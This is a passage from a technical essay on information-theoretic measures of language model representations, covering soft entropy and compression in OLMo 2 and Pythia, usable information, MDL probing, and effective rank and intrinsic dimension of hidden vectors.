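Each bigram label includes the current token's label, so subtracting the token's share of the entropy from the bigram's gives the amount added by the previous token. If the current token accounts for 0.10 of the entropy scale and the bigram for 0.16, the previous token adds 0.06. By this method, most of the entropy in the OLMo 2 models reflects the last four tokens, and the current token accounts for more of it in the 1B model than in the larger models.

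### Training runs

OLMo 2 suits this kind of analysis because its developers published checkpoints from throughout training. In the 7B model, complexity and expressivity first rose together. Then, as the model's loss on C4 began to level off, complexity fell while token-level expressivity stayed about the same, so their ratio moved towards 1. Expressivity measured with trigram and quadgram labels fell as well. *Why the researchers at Cohere and Princeton think AI learns by forgetting* (Bhatia, 2026) reports Conklin's finding that the model's path formed a "7" in the information plane.

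The 32B model followed the same two phases. The 1B model completed the first phase but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from a ratio of 1. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of parameters to compress data of a given complexity. They conclude that models below 7 billion parameters struggle to compress.

Their other training runs fit the first suggestion better than the second. The Pythia models all trained on about 300 billion tokens, far fewer than OLMo 2, and there the 1.4B model compressed while the 6.9B model was still expanding late in training. Dividing training tokens by parameters puts the runs in a different order from size:

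| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.3 trillion | 43 | Still expanding |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.3 trillion | 214 | Compresses |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4 trillion | 4,000 | Oscillates and drifts away from a ratio of 1 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11 trillion | 6,500 | Compresses somewhat, but stays further from 1 than OLMo 2 7B and 32B |

If OLMo 2 7B saw as many tokens as the 1B model, it was trained on about 570 tokens per parameter, which is between Pythia 1.4B and OLMo 2 1B. So compression may require enough data to finish the first phase but not so much that the model can't organise it. Conklin and colleagues explain the Pythia results in much the same way and call the 6.9B model undertrained. The three model families also differ in data and training methods, so training one architecture on several amounts of the same data would be a much better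 test.

Two smaller SmolLM2 models showed little compression, but their published checkpoints start too late to reveal much about the early phase. In the thesis, overall entropy fell late in training in five runs of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which is also evidence against a threshold at 7 billion parameters. Overall entropy did not fall in five runs of BERT. BERT's vectors came to reflect more of the surrounding text without becoming more concentrated, so a model can learn context without this kind of compression.

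The two phases in OLMo 2 7B do not depend on minor choices in the measurement. They appeared with 50 reference directions instead of 100, with two other datasets instead of C4, and with tokens weighted equally instead of by frequency.

### Correlations with benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues then compared 75 finished open-weight models by placing them in the information plane. The models clustered near the line where expressivity equals complexity. The researchers also had average scores for 47 of these models, from six families, on six benchmarks covering expert knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and instruction following.

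These scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the token-level optimality ratio. Their correlation with complexity alone was −0.38, so models that clustered less by the current token tended to score higher. Their correlation with expressivity alone was close to zero, at 0.08.

The 47 models are not independent, because models in the same family share training data and methods. If they were independent, a correlation of 0.52 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.70. Conklin and colleagues also calculated correlations controlling for the number of parameters, but this does not remove differences between families. Families also use different tokenizers, so the same passage of C4 produces different labels for different models. A family might have lower complexity partly because of how its tokenizer splits text.

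The correlation with preference information was much higher, at 0.76. Preference information is the mutual information between the hidden vectors and a label that marks a response as "preferred" or "rejected" by raters. Conklin and colleagues measured it using a dataset that pairs each prompt with one response of each kind. In the Llama family, models had more preference information after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and produce responses people like. Gemma 3 showed the same effect, but earlier Gemma models showed no clear pattern.

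I would not read the 0.76 as a result about efficiency. Preference information is not measured as a share of the total information in the vectors. Raters in this dataset often preferred a response because it was more correct or relevant, so a model whose vectors separate good answers from bad ones should do well on benchmarks that test for good answers, however much other information those vectors store. Conklin and colleagues make a similar point about the dataset.

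The correlations also vary by benchmark. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as word limits, had a correlation of only 0.07 with optimality but 0.39 with preference information. One possible reason is that post-training changes the model's purpose. Conklin argues in *I am, myself, a lossy compression* that post-training changes the relevant output from the next token of ordinary text to a response people prefer, and that the model loses information useful only for continuing text. The measurements only partly support this, since post-training often added preference information but barely changed complexity.

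An experiment in Conklin's thesis has better controls but a smaller range. Conklin took 25 copies of BERT that differed only in their random starting weights, measured the entropy of their vectors on C4, and compared the results with accuracy after further training on specific tasks. The share of entropy that reflected neighbouring tokens correlated at 0.41 with accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another. The share that reflected the current token correlated at 0.25 with accuracy at judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Overall entropy did not predict accuracy on either task.

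That pattern makes sense, because single words often indicate a sentence's mood but are rarely enough to answer a question of logic. The correlations are less reliable than they look, though, because each copy went through the further training five times, giving 125 accuracy scores but only 25 distinct measurements of the vectors. With 25 data points, a correlation of 0.41 would only just reach the usual threshold for significance, and 0.25 would fall well short.

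### Angles and the 6.6-bit ceiling

Soft entropy depends only on angles. In the version of the pet vector with its four states at −3, −1, 1 and 3 on a line, the sign gives the animal and the size gives the setting. Step 1 turns both positive numbers into 1 and both negative numbers into −1, so the estimate omits the indoor/outdoor bit, even though the vector still contains it.

Conklin and colleagues defend comparing vectors by their cosines, which ignores length, by noting that language researchers routinely do this. They also cite evidence that length mostly reflects how common a word is, and point out that using distances would require an extra pass through the data to find the range of the vectors. These are good practical reasons, but they don't establish whether length matters more in some models than in others.

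A code with 100 reference directions also cannot represent more than 6.64 bits per layer, however wide the vector is. The highest token complexity of any finished model was 0.15, or about 1 bit. A hidden vector must hold more than this about the current token, since 1 bit can only distinguish two equally likely tokens. Conklin and colleagues use the estimates to compare models on the same data, and do not claim to measure the true entropy.

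The true mutual information with the input would not be useful anyway, because it stays constant during training, as it does in Goldfeld and colleagues' small deterministic networks. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that transformers of this kind almost surely give different prompts different hidden vectors at the last token, and that training by gradient descent does not change this. The rise and fall measured in OLMo 2 was therefore a change in how tightly the vectors clustered by angle.

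Conklin's essay supports the claim that learning is forgetting by arguing that a model has to forget, because trillions of tokens of training text cannot fit into billions of weights. That may well be true of the weights, but soft entropy measures hidden vectors. A layer can cluster its vectors more tightly without the model losing any facts from its training data.

Soft weights further lower the maximum complexity. With 100 directions and the calibrated temperature, a single vector typically gives around half its weight to the closest direction and spreads the rest over others, so its weights have an entropy of a little under 3 bits. That entropy would remain even if every vector had its own label. Complexity therefore cannot go much above 3.8 bits, or about 0.6 on the scale from 0 to 1.

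This lower ceiling is a problem for one of Conklin and colleagues' arguments. The best possible expressivity stops rising once a vector holds all the information the input carries about the output. They estimate from token counts in text that this saturation point is at a complexity of 0.7, and because the highest complexity of any model is 0.15, they conclude that all the models are far below it. But soft entropy could not reach 0.7 for any model, so the two numbers are on different scales.

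### Whether a ratio of 1 is the limit

Conklin and colleagues treat the line where expressivity equals complexity as the bound on optimal compression. This assumes that the best possible representation can reach the line and that no representation can cross it. Neither assumption holds in general for token labels.

A representation can reach the line if the input completely determines the output. *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows this with a vector that copies the correct output with some fixed probability and is otherwise blank. All the information this vector holds about the input is also information about the output, so its ratio is 1.

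The construction works for any probability above zero, so a representation can have perfect optimality while holding very little information. A pet vector that gives the animal for one photograph in 100 and is blank for the rest has an optimality of 1 but holds only 0.01 bits about the animal. As Kolchinsky and colleagues argue, being optimal in this sense does not make a representation useful, so expressivity should be reported alongside optimality.

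In ordinary text, many different tokens can follow the same passage, so the input does not determine the output. *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (2019) proves that in this case the highest possible ratio equals the contraction coefficient, a property of the data that measures how much of the difference between two input distributions survives in the outputs. If the input is a fair coin flip and the output is a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, the coefficient is (1 − 2 × 0.1)², or 0.64, so no representation of the input can have a higher ratio.

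The ratio of 0.64 is itself a limit, because *On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality* (2013) notes that the highest ratio occurs as the information about the input shrinks towards zero. A vector that records the coin flip perfectly has a complexity of 1 bit and an expressivity of 0.53 bits. Its ratio of 0.53 is well below 1, but it is the highest possible for a representation with that much complexity.

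Conklin and colleagues note in a footnote that their line is generally looser than the true bound. They tried to compute the true bound with an iterative algorithm, but it failed to converge for tokenizers with more than 50,000 tokens. So a model at 0.6 might be close to the best possible compression or far from it. Comparisons between checkpoints of one model are safer, because the text and tokenizer stay the same, and so does the true bound.

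The second assumption, that no representation can cross the line, comes from the data processing inequality. The inequality applies if the input $X$ is all the preceding text, but not if $X$ is only the current token, because attention also brings in information from earlier tokens.

A model might receive one of four equally likely prompts, "The capital of France is" or the same sentence with Japan, Egypt or Peru. The current token is always "is", so the vector there can hold no information about it, and complexity is zero. But if the vector encodes the country, it holds 2 bits of information about the next token, so expressivity exceeds complexity and the ratio of expressivity to complexity is infinite. Bigram labels fix this example because they include the country, but they would fail in a longer sentence where other words separate the country from "is".

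Conklin and colleagues treat the short labels as approximations to the full context, and they report that complexity begins to converge at four tokens. Some of their quadgram estimates cross the line, which they attribute to noise because most quadgrams are rare and all the models lie close to the line. Noise is a plausible explanation, but with labels this short, a model could cross the line even with unlimited data.

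Rare labels could also explain why the ratio gets closer to 1 as the labels get longer. If every label occurs only once, each group contains a single vector, whether the grouping is by preceding or by following text. The two average group entropies are then identical, so complexity equals expressivity and the ratio is exactly 1 for any model, including an untrained one. Complexity and expressivity also both fall whenever the overall entropy falls, as they did in OLMo 2 7B with trigram and quadgram labels.

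Conklin and colleagues offer a different explanation, that preceding and following text come from the same distribution and are hard to compress separately. The estimates for tokens, bigrams and trigrams had begun to settle by 5,000 passages, so they are more trustworthy than the quadgram estimates, though they could still be biased. Shuffling the labels among the vectors, with each label's frequency unchanged, would show how much of a ratio near 1 comes from rare labels alone.

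## Information that a simple reader can extract

Suppose one layer of the pet network encrypts its answer. It pads the word "cat" or "dog" with random characters so that no two messages look alike, then encrypts the result with a public key. Each encrypted message still belongs to exactly one animal, so the layer's hidden vector carries 1 bit about the animal, the same amount as a vector with +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. But nobody could use the encrypted bit without the private key.

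*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans even if nobody can decrypt them, because mutual information includes everything that a reader with unlimited computing power could recover.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) showed in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that if BERT gives every sentence its own set of vectors, a reader could in principle recover the sentence from them, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence does. The argument doesn't depend on training, so it also applies to a copy of BERT with random weights.

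### Usable information

Xu and colleagues replace the unlimited reader with a limited one. They fix a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Each predictor $f$ takes a hidden vector and gives a probability for every possible label. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average cost, in bits, that any predictor in the family can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid Z) = \min_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f(Y \mid Z)\big].$$

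$H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest cost for predictors that do not see the vector. Usable information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid Z).$$

Usable information cannot be negative, because Xu and colleagues require every family of predictors to include some that ignore the vector. If the family contains all possible functions, usable information equals mutual information. Unlike mutual information, usable information depends on which variable is used to predict the other. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy but factoring their product is hard, so for a reader with realistic computing power, the primes hold far more usable information about the product than the product holds about them.

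Usable information can be lower than mutual information, as the pet vector on a line shows. Indoor photographs are at −1 and 3, outdoor ones are at −3 and 1, and positive numbers mean cats. If the family is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability with an S-shaped curve, the usable information about the animal is 1 bit. But the best logistic curve still leaves 0.85 bits of uncertainty about the setting, so the usable information about the setting is 0.15 bits, although the mutual information is 1 bit.

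Suppose another layer subtracts 2 from positive numbers and adds 2 to negative ones. Both kinds of indoor photograph move to 1 and both kinds of outdoor photograph move to −1, so the usable information about the setting rises from 0.15 bits to 1 bit. The bit about the animal is lost, because cats and dogs now share the same two positions. The data processing inequality rules out such a rise for mutual information, but it does not apply to usable information. Xu and colleagues argue that usable information therefore suits machine learning better, because a network's later layers are meant to make the answer easier to read.

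### Guarantees from a finite sample

Limiting the reader also makes information easier to measure. McAllester and Stratos showed that guaranteeing 100 bits of mutual information would take trillions of samples, because the data could contain a relationship of any complexity. Usable information includes only relationships that a known family of predictors can express, so a researcher only has to estimate the average loss of the best predictor in that family.

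Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the estimate from $N$ examples misses the true value by no more than

$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

$B$ bounds the absolute value of the predictors' log-probabilities. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well the family can fit noise in a sample of size $N$. It typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so halving the error takes four times as many examples.

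For linear prediction of a numerical target, the theorem has a version with explicit constants. If the hidden vectors and the targets have a length of at most 1, then 10,000 examples guarantee an error below 0.32 nats with 90% probability, and a million examples lower that bound to 0.03. The formula includes the vector's length but not its width. A vector of 4,096 numbers that are each about 1 in size has a length of 64, and with vectors that long, the bound from 10,000 examples exceeds 200 nats. The theorem therefore explains why the estimate converges, but researchers can rarely use it to decide how many labels to collect for a real model.

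### Codelength

Researchers were training limited readers, called probes, on hidden vectors long before Xu and colleagues defined usable information. A probe is a small model that learns to predict a label, such as a word's part of speech, from the vectors while the network stays fixed. Researchers usually score a probe by its accuracy, but this can be misleading because a probe with enough training data can learn a task that has little to do with how the network organises its vectors.

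Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, therefore proposed measuring the codelength, the number of bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the hidden vectors. Their online code works like this:

1. The sender and receiver agree on a probe, its random starting weights and its training procedure, and divide the labels into blocks.
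2. The sender transmits the first block without using the vectors, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ possible labels.
3. Both sides train the probe on the labels transmitted so far. They get identical probes, so the sender never has to transmit the weights.
4. The sender encodes the next block with the probe's probabilities, paying $-\log_2 p$ bits for a label to which the probe gave probability $p$.
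5. Both sides retrain the probe on everything transmitted so far, and repeat steps 4 and 5 until no labels are left.

The codelength is the total number of bits. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, and most later blocks were about as large as all the earlier ones combined.

Suppose there are 1,600 labels, half "cat" and half "dog", and two hidden vectors. Vector A stores the animal as the sign of one number, so the probe learns to read it from 100 examples. Vector B spreads this information across a complicated pattern that takes the probe 800 examples to learn. The probe ends up 97% accurate with both vectors. If it assigns each guess a probability of 0.97, encoding a label takes 0.04 bits when the guess is correct and 5.06 bits when it is wrong, or 0.19 bits on average.

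| Labels in block | Accuracy with A | Bits with A | Accuracy with B | Bits with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | No probe yet | 100 | No probe yet | 100 |
| Next 100 | 97% | 19 | 50% | 100 |
| Next 200 | 97% | 39 | 75% | 162 |
| Next 400 | 97% | 78 | 89% | 200 |
| Last 800 | 97% | 156 | 97% | 156 |
| Total | | 392 | | 718 |

The final probes are equally good, but encoding the labels takes almost twice as many bits with vector B. If both sides had started with the final probe, encoding all 1,600 labels would have taken 311 bits with either vector. The remaining 81 bits for A and 407 bits for B are the extra bits needed while the probe was learning to read the vector.

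Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, apply much the same subtraction to whole datasets instead of hidden vectors. They estimate how much structure a reader with limited computing power can learn from the data, most simply by measuring the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss. A good pseudorandom number generator is a short program, but its output has almost no structure that such a reader can learn, because without the seed the reader can't find the pattern in any reasonable time.

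Voita and Titov tested codelength on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Its layer 0 gives each word the same vector in every context, and layers 1 and 2 add context. They trained probes to predict real part-of-speech tags and, separately, tags chosen at random for each word in the vocabulary. A probe can learn the random tags only by memorising each word's tag.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
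|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, codelengths indicate that ELMo's word vectors encode grammar better than random tags, even though accuracy is higher for the random tags. Across ten probe sizes and depths, accuracy at layer 0 put the two tasks in the wrong order eight times, and codelength never did. For the real tags, whether layer 1 or layer 2 had the higher accuracy depended on the probe's random seed, while the codelengths for the two layers stayed well apart.

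A second method, the variational code, transmits the probe's weights explicitly and uses few bits for weights that don't need to be precise. It gave similar results, with 163 kilobits for the real tags at layer 0 and 267 for the random ones. It also removes units that take more bits to transmit than they save, which shows how large a probe each task needs. The probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Only 33 and 49 units remained for the real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for the random tags.

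Codelength has its own weakness, which is that its ranking of two representations can depend on how many labels the researcher happened to collect. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a task in which the input is a string of bits and the label is whether a certain secret subset of them contains an odd number of ones. One representation is a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong, and the other is the raw string. With 100 bits and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, encoding each label takes 0.47 bits given the copy, however many examples there are. Given the raw string, each of the first 100 or so labels takes a full bit, after which a probe that can solve systems of equations can identify the secret subset and predict the rest, so they take no further bits. The noisy copy therefore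 has the shorter code until there are a little over 200 labels, when the raw string overtakes it.

Whitney and colleagues propose fixing a target loss instead and counting only the bits above it, a measure called surplus description length. With a target of 0.2 bits per label, it is 80 bits for vector A and 402 for vector B, and more labels would not change either number. It is infinite for the noisy copy, which never reaches the target. That seems right to me, but the method needs enough labels to reach the target.

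### Codelengths in larger models

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, used codelength to compare models of different sizes. They trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters from new random seeds, giving ten runs per size. At checkpoints throughout training, they fitted linear probes for seven tasks to a learned weighted average of all the layers' vectors. They then divided each codelength by the codelength for the same model before training. A ratio near 0 means that training made the labels much easier to read, and a ratio of 1 means that it made no difference.

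The ratio began to fall after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and settled at around 10,000 steps. On grammatical tasks, such as tagging parts of speech, models of all sizes ended up with similar ratios. On tasks that depend more on meaning, such as recognising names or judging sentiment, models above 100 million parameters ended up with ratios 5 to 10 percentage points lower than those of smaller models. Results were mostly consistent across seeds, so this gap is unlikely to be due to chance differences between runs.

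I would not treat 100 million parameters as a threshold, though, because the model sizes jump from 70 to 160 million and only two lie above that gap. Conklin and colleagues suggested a threshold of 7 billion, but they used different models and a different measure, soft entropy. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, soft entropy was still falling long after these codelengths had settled.

Probe performance improves steadily with model size rather than jumping at a threshold. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), linear probes distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences on 13.4% of 67 test sets for the smallest Pythia model and on 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. Among 25 models, the number of parameters was the best predictor of success.

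Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, also varied the number of labels, from 32 to a million, on 20 models with up to 72 billion parameters. One task was to tell true statements from false ones that differ only in the answer. They measured error as the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement and a random false one in the wrong order, which is 0.5 for guessing. In the Qwen2.5 family, the error with a million labels fell from 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.056 for the largest, or by about 14% with each doubling in size. The number of labels needed to get halfway from guessing to a model's lowest error fell from 8,200 to 240.

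That second result is the closest thing to a codelength comparison at this scale, and it suggests that larger models store the distinction in a form that is much easier for a probe to learn. But a small model may lack the information about where a given soldier served, in which case no arrangement of its vectors could help the probe. A wider vector also gives the probe more parameters. The effect of size also varies by model family. Doubling it cut the error by 24% in Qwen3.5 but by only 7% in Ministral-3.

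### Recovering the input tokens

Probes can also target the input itself. Wang, Ding and Zou (2025), in *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information*, trained a linear decoder for each of seven models to recover a text's tokens from the vectors just before the last layer. They use the share of tokens recovered, $P$, as a stand-in for mutual information, based on a lower bound derived from Fano's inequality:

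$$\text{average information per token} \ge P \log_2(|V|-1) - H_b(P).$$

Here $|V|$ is the vocabulary size and $H_b(P)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $P$. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and 80% of tokens recovered, the bound is 11.3 bits per token.

The bound assumes that all tokens are equally common, which is far from true in real text. If 90% of a text's tokens were "the", a decoder that ignored the vectors and always answered "the" would recover 90% of them. The formula would give 13 bits, even though the decoder got no information from the vectors. The recovery scores are still useful for comparing models, but they don't measure information in bits.

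Wang and colleagues trained the decoders on encyclopedia text and tested them on other kinds of text. The table gives two scores for news articles. Token F1 measures how many individual tokens match, and BLEU-4 also rewards matching runs of up to four tokens.

| Model | Type | Token F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Encoder | 0.888 | 0.355 |
| RoBERTa-large | Encoder | 0.877 | 0.658 |
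| OPT | Decoder | 0.818 | 0.548 |
| Mistral | Decoder | 0.782 | 0.503 |
| Llama 2 | Decoder | 0.769 | 0.471 |
| GPT-Neo | Decoder | 0.768 | 0.454 |
| Falcon | Decoder | 0.706 | 0.389 |

Encoders, which attend to the text on both sides of a token, had higher F1 scores than decoders, which attend only to the preceding text and are trained to predict what comes next. This was true even though some of the decoders have 7 billion parameters and the encoders have at most a few hundred million. But the ranking depends on which score is used, since DistilBERT had the best F1 score and the worst BLEU-4 score.

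In RoBERTa, recovery declined gradually from the first layer to the last. In OPT, it rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. Wang and colleagues describe the fall as forgetting, in which the model discards details of the input to predict the next token. But recovery by a linear decoder would also fall if the model kept those details in a form the decoder can't read. Transformers of this kind almost never give two prompts the same vector, so the second explanation must be at least partly right.

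Wang and colleagues treat high token recovery as a sign of understanding, whereas Conklin and colleagues' optimality ratio penalizes information about the input. To support their view, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three decoders to make tokens easier to recover, and the models then did better on other tasks. For example, OPT's accuracy at classifying news rose from 70.6% to 76.0%. But they compared the fine-tuned models with the originals, so some of the gain could come from the extra training itself. The two views may suit different uses, since a search engine needs vectors that preserve what a document says, while a model can predict the next token without keeping all of it.

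### Whether the choice of probe matters

All of these results depend on the researcher's choice of probe. Pimentel and colleagues object that this is the wrong way to find out what a vector contains. A probe's cross-entropy equals the true remaining uncertainty plus the probe's error, so a better probe always gives a better estimate of mutual information. By this argument, choosing a simple probe only adds error, and there is no real difference between a vector that encodes a task and a probe that has learned it.

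"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" recommends using the best probe that can be trained, and it reports a search for the best deep probe in eleven languages. The baseline was fastText vectors, which represent each word without its context. BERT's vectors gave more information about parts of speech than the baseline in only five languages. They gave more information about grammatical relations between words in all eleven, but at most 12% more.

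In Turkish, probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech when using BERT's vectors and 0.23 bits when using fastText's. These figures cannot reflect the true mutual information, because BERT's vector also determines which word it represents and so must hold at least as much information as fastText's. Pimentel and colleagues explain that the probe had too few examples to learn to extract the word from BERT's vector. Even their best probes therefore measured how easily information could be extracted, and Pimentel and colleagues call for a proper definition of ease of extraction.

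Usable information is defined relative to a family of probes. The objection that its value depends on this choice is correct, but the dependence is appropriate because whether information is usable depends on what the reader can do with it. A linear classifier can't use an encrypted label, but someone with the key can, so a single number would be wrong for at least one of them. The dependence does rule out claims about what a vector contains in itself, so a low score for a linear probe shows only that linear probes can't read the label.

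*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) later offered a definition that also limits the reader's data. The reader starts with no knowledge of how the vectors relate to the labels and updates its beliefs with each example. As examples accumulate, the information it extracts approaches Xu and colleagues' usable information, or mutual information if the reader's model family includes the true relationship. With few examples, the information can be negative. This happened with BERT's high-dimensional vectors, because the reader overfitted and predicted the labels worse than if it had ignored the vectors.

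The network itself is the most relevant reader for measuring its own efficiency. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compares two readers at each layer, a trained linear probe and the model's own output matrix, which converts the last hidden vector into token probabilities. If the probe extracts more, the layer holds information that the output does not yet fully reflect. The output matrix needs no further training, so there is no probe to choose, but it can miss information at an early layer that later layers would make readable.

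Similarity scores that don't specify a reader may still depend on one. Researchers often compare two networks with scores such as CKA, which measures whether inputs that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) measured how well one network's vectors can predict the other's, using a fixed family of transformations as the reader. In fully connected image classifiers, when the family was limited to rotations and uniform scaling, this measure accounted for 94% of the variation in CKA, and for 91% and 65% of the variation in two other similarity scores, RSA and SVCCA.

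The similarity between the two layouts of the pet vector depends on the family of maps allowed. A linear map turns the square layout into the line exactly. In the opposite direction, the best linear map explains 80% of the variation in the animal and 20% of the variation in the setting, or half of the total. Almudévar and Ortega use the lower of the two scores, so the layouts have a similarity of 0.5 for linear maps and 1 if the family includes suitable non-linear ones. In their experiments, similarity rose whenever they allowed a wider family. They regard the choice of family as a freedom because it lets researchers match the family to the reader they care about. They have not yet tested the approach on transformers.

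## Counting the directions a representation uses

Counting the directions along which hidden vectors vary is simpler than probing and requires neither labels nor a trained probe. If a layer has a width of 4,096 but its vectors vary along only 50 directions, most of the width is unused.

### Eigenvalues

To find the directions, researchers run many inputs through the network, record one layer's vectors and subtract the average vector from each. Then, for every pair of positions in the vector, they multiply the two numbers and average the product over all inputs. These averages fill the covariance matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each number in the vector. The diagonal holds the variance of each number, and the other entries show which numbers rise and fall together.

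The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions, and the vectors' coordinates along them are uncorrelated. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one of these directions. In the pet vector's square layout, where each number is +1 or −1, both eigenvalues are 1. In the line layout, where the points are at −3, −1, 1 and 3, one eigenvalue is 5 and the other is 0.

The eigenvalues can mislead if the average isn't subtracted first. Adding 10 to the first number of every pet vector doesn't change the distances between the states, but without the subtraction the eigenvalues would be 101 and 1, as if almost all the variation lay along one direction. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which examines how alike language models' answers are, subtracts the average from its vectors because the average direction would otherwise dominate the eigenvalues.

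### Soft rank and hard rank

Dividing each eigenvalue by their total gives shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, so the formulas for the entropy of a probability distribution apply to them. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) uses the Rényi entropies, a family with one adjustable number $\alpha$, to define a family of effective ranks:

$$R_\alpha = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

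If $k$ directions have equal shares and the rest have none, every member of the family equals $k$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the formula becomes the exponential of the ordinary entropy, which is the soft rank. At $\alpha = 2$ it is the hard rank, also called the participation ratio:

$$R_1 = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

If four directions have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy of the shares is 0.940 nats, so the soft rank is $e^{0.940}$, or 2.56. The squared shares add up to 0.52, so the hard rank is 1/0.52, or 1.92.

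A higher $\alpha$ gives small shares less influence. At zero, every direction with any variance counts fully, so the result is the ordinary rank of 4. At very high values only the largest share matters, and the result approaches 1/0.7, or 1.43. The soft rank is therefore never below the hard rank, but it can be far above it. If one direction has half the variance and 500 others have a thousandth each, the soft rank is 45 and the hard rank is 4. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) uses hard rank to count dominant directions and soft rank to include the many weak ones. Which number is more informative depends on whether the weak directions carry anything the network uses, which can't be determined from the eigenvalues alone.

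Some papers apply the soft-rank formula to singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the shares more even, which raises the effective rank of the same four directions from 2.56 to 3.58. Effective ranks from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same version of the formula.

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related measure called matrix-based entropy. It is the Rényi entropy of the eigenvalue shares of the Gram matrix, the table of dot products between all pairs of vectors. If the vectors average to zero, the Gram matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, up to a constant factor, and matrix-based entropy with $\alpha = 1$ is the logarithm of the soft rank. Using the Gram matrix takes less computation when there are fewer vectors than dimensions.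 For a prompt of 100 tokens in a model of width 4,096, it has 100 rows instead of 4,096. The number of tokens also limits the result, since 100 vectors cannot have a soft rank above 100.

### Curved surfaces

Eigenvalues measure variance along straight directions, so a soft rank computed from them can exceed the number of coordinates needed to locate a point. Points on a circle vary equally along two directions, so their soft rank is 2, although a single angle is enough to locate each point. A curve that winds through ten dimensions can have a soft rank near 10, even though one number is enough to locate any point on it.

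Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on such a surface. Estimators of it look only at close neighbours, because, as *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) explains, curved surfaces of this kind look flat at short range. The TwoNN method, which *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) applies to six language models, measures the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour and to its second nearest. On a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions it is typically only 7% farther, because space grows so quickly with distance. If $\mu_i$ is the ratio of the two distances for point $i$, the estimated dimension is

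$$\hat k = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \mu_i}.$$

Noise scatters points in every direction, so at very short range it can make a low-dimensional surface look high-dimensional. GRIDE, a later method described in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), therefore compares more distant neighbours. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-8B at six neighbourhood sizes, comparing the 8th and 16th neighbours at the smallest size and the 256th and 512th at the largest. Small neighbourhoods describe a point's immediate surroundings and large ones describe the overall layout, so a reported dimension is hard to interpret without its neighbourhood size.

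In all six models tested in *Latent Semantic Manifolds*, intrinsic dimension rose from the first layer to a peak in the middle layers. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) also found a rise, mainly in the early layers, in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Earlier studies took such peaks as a sign that a model is forming abstract information about grammar and meaning. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues, 2026) found some indirect support for this. It used two models' vectors for image captions to predict the brain activity of people looking at the images. The predictions were best just after the last high-dimensional phase, at layers 26 to 29 in one model and 31 to 35 in the other. However, the study covered only two models, and the timing alone doesn't show that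 the rise in dimension produced the useful information.

### From directions to bits

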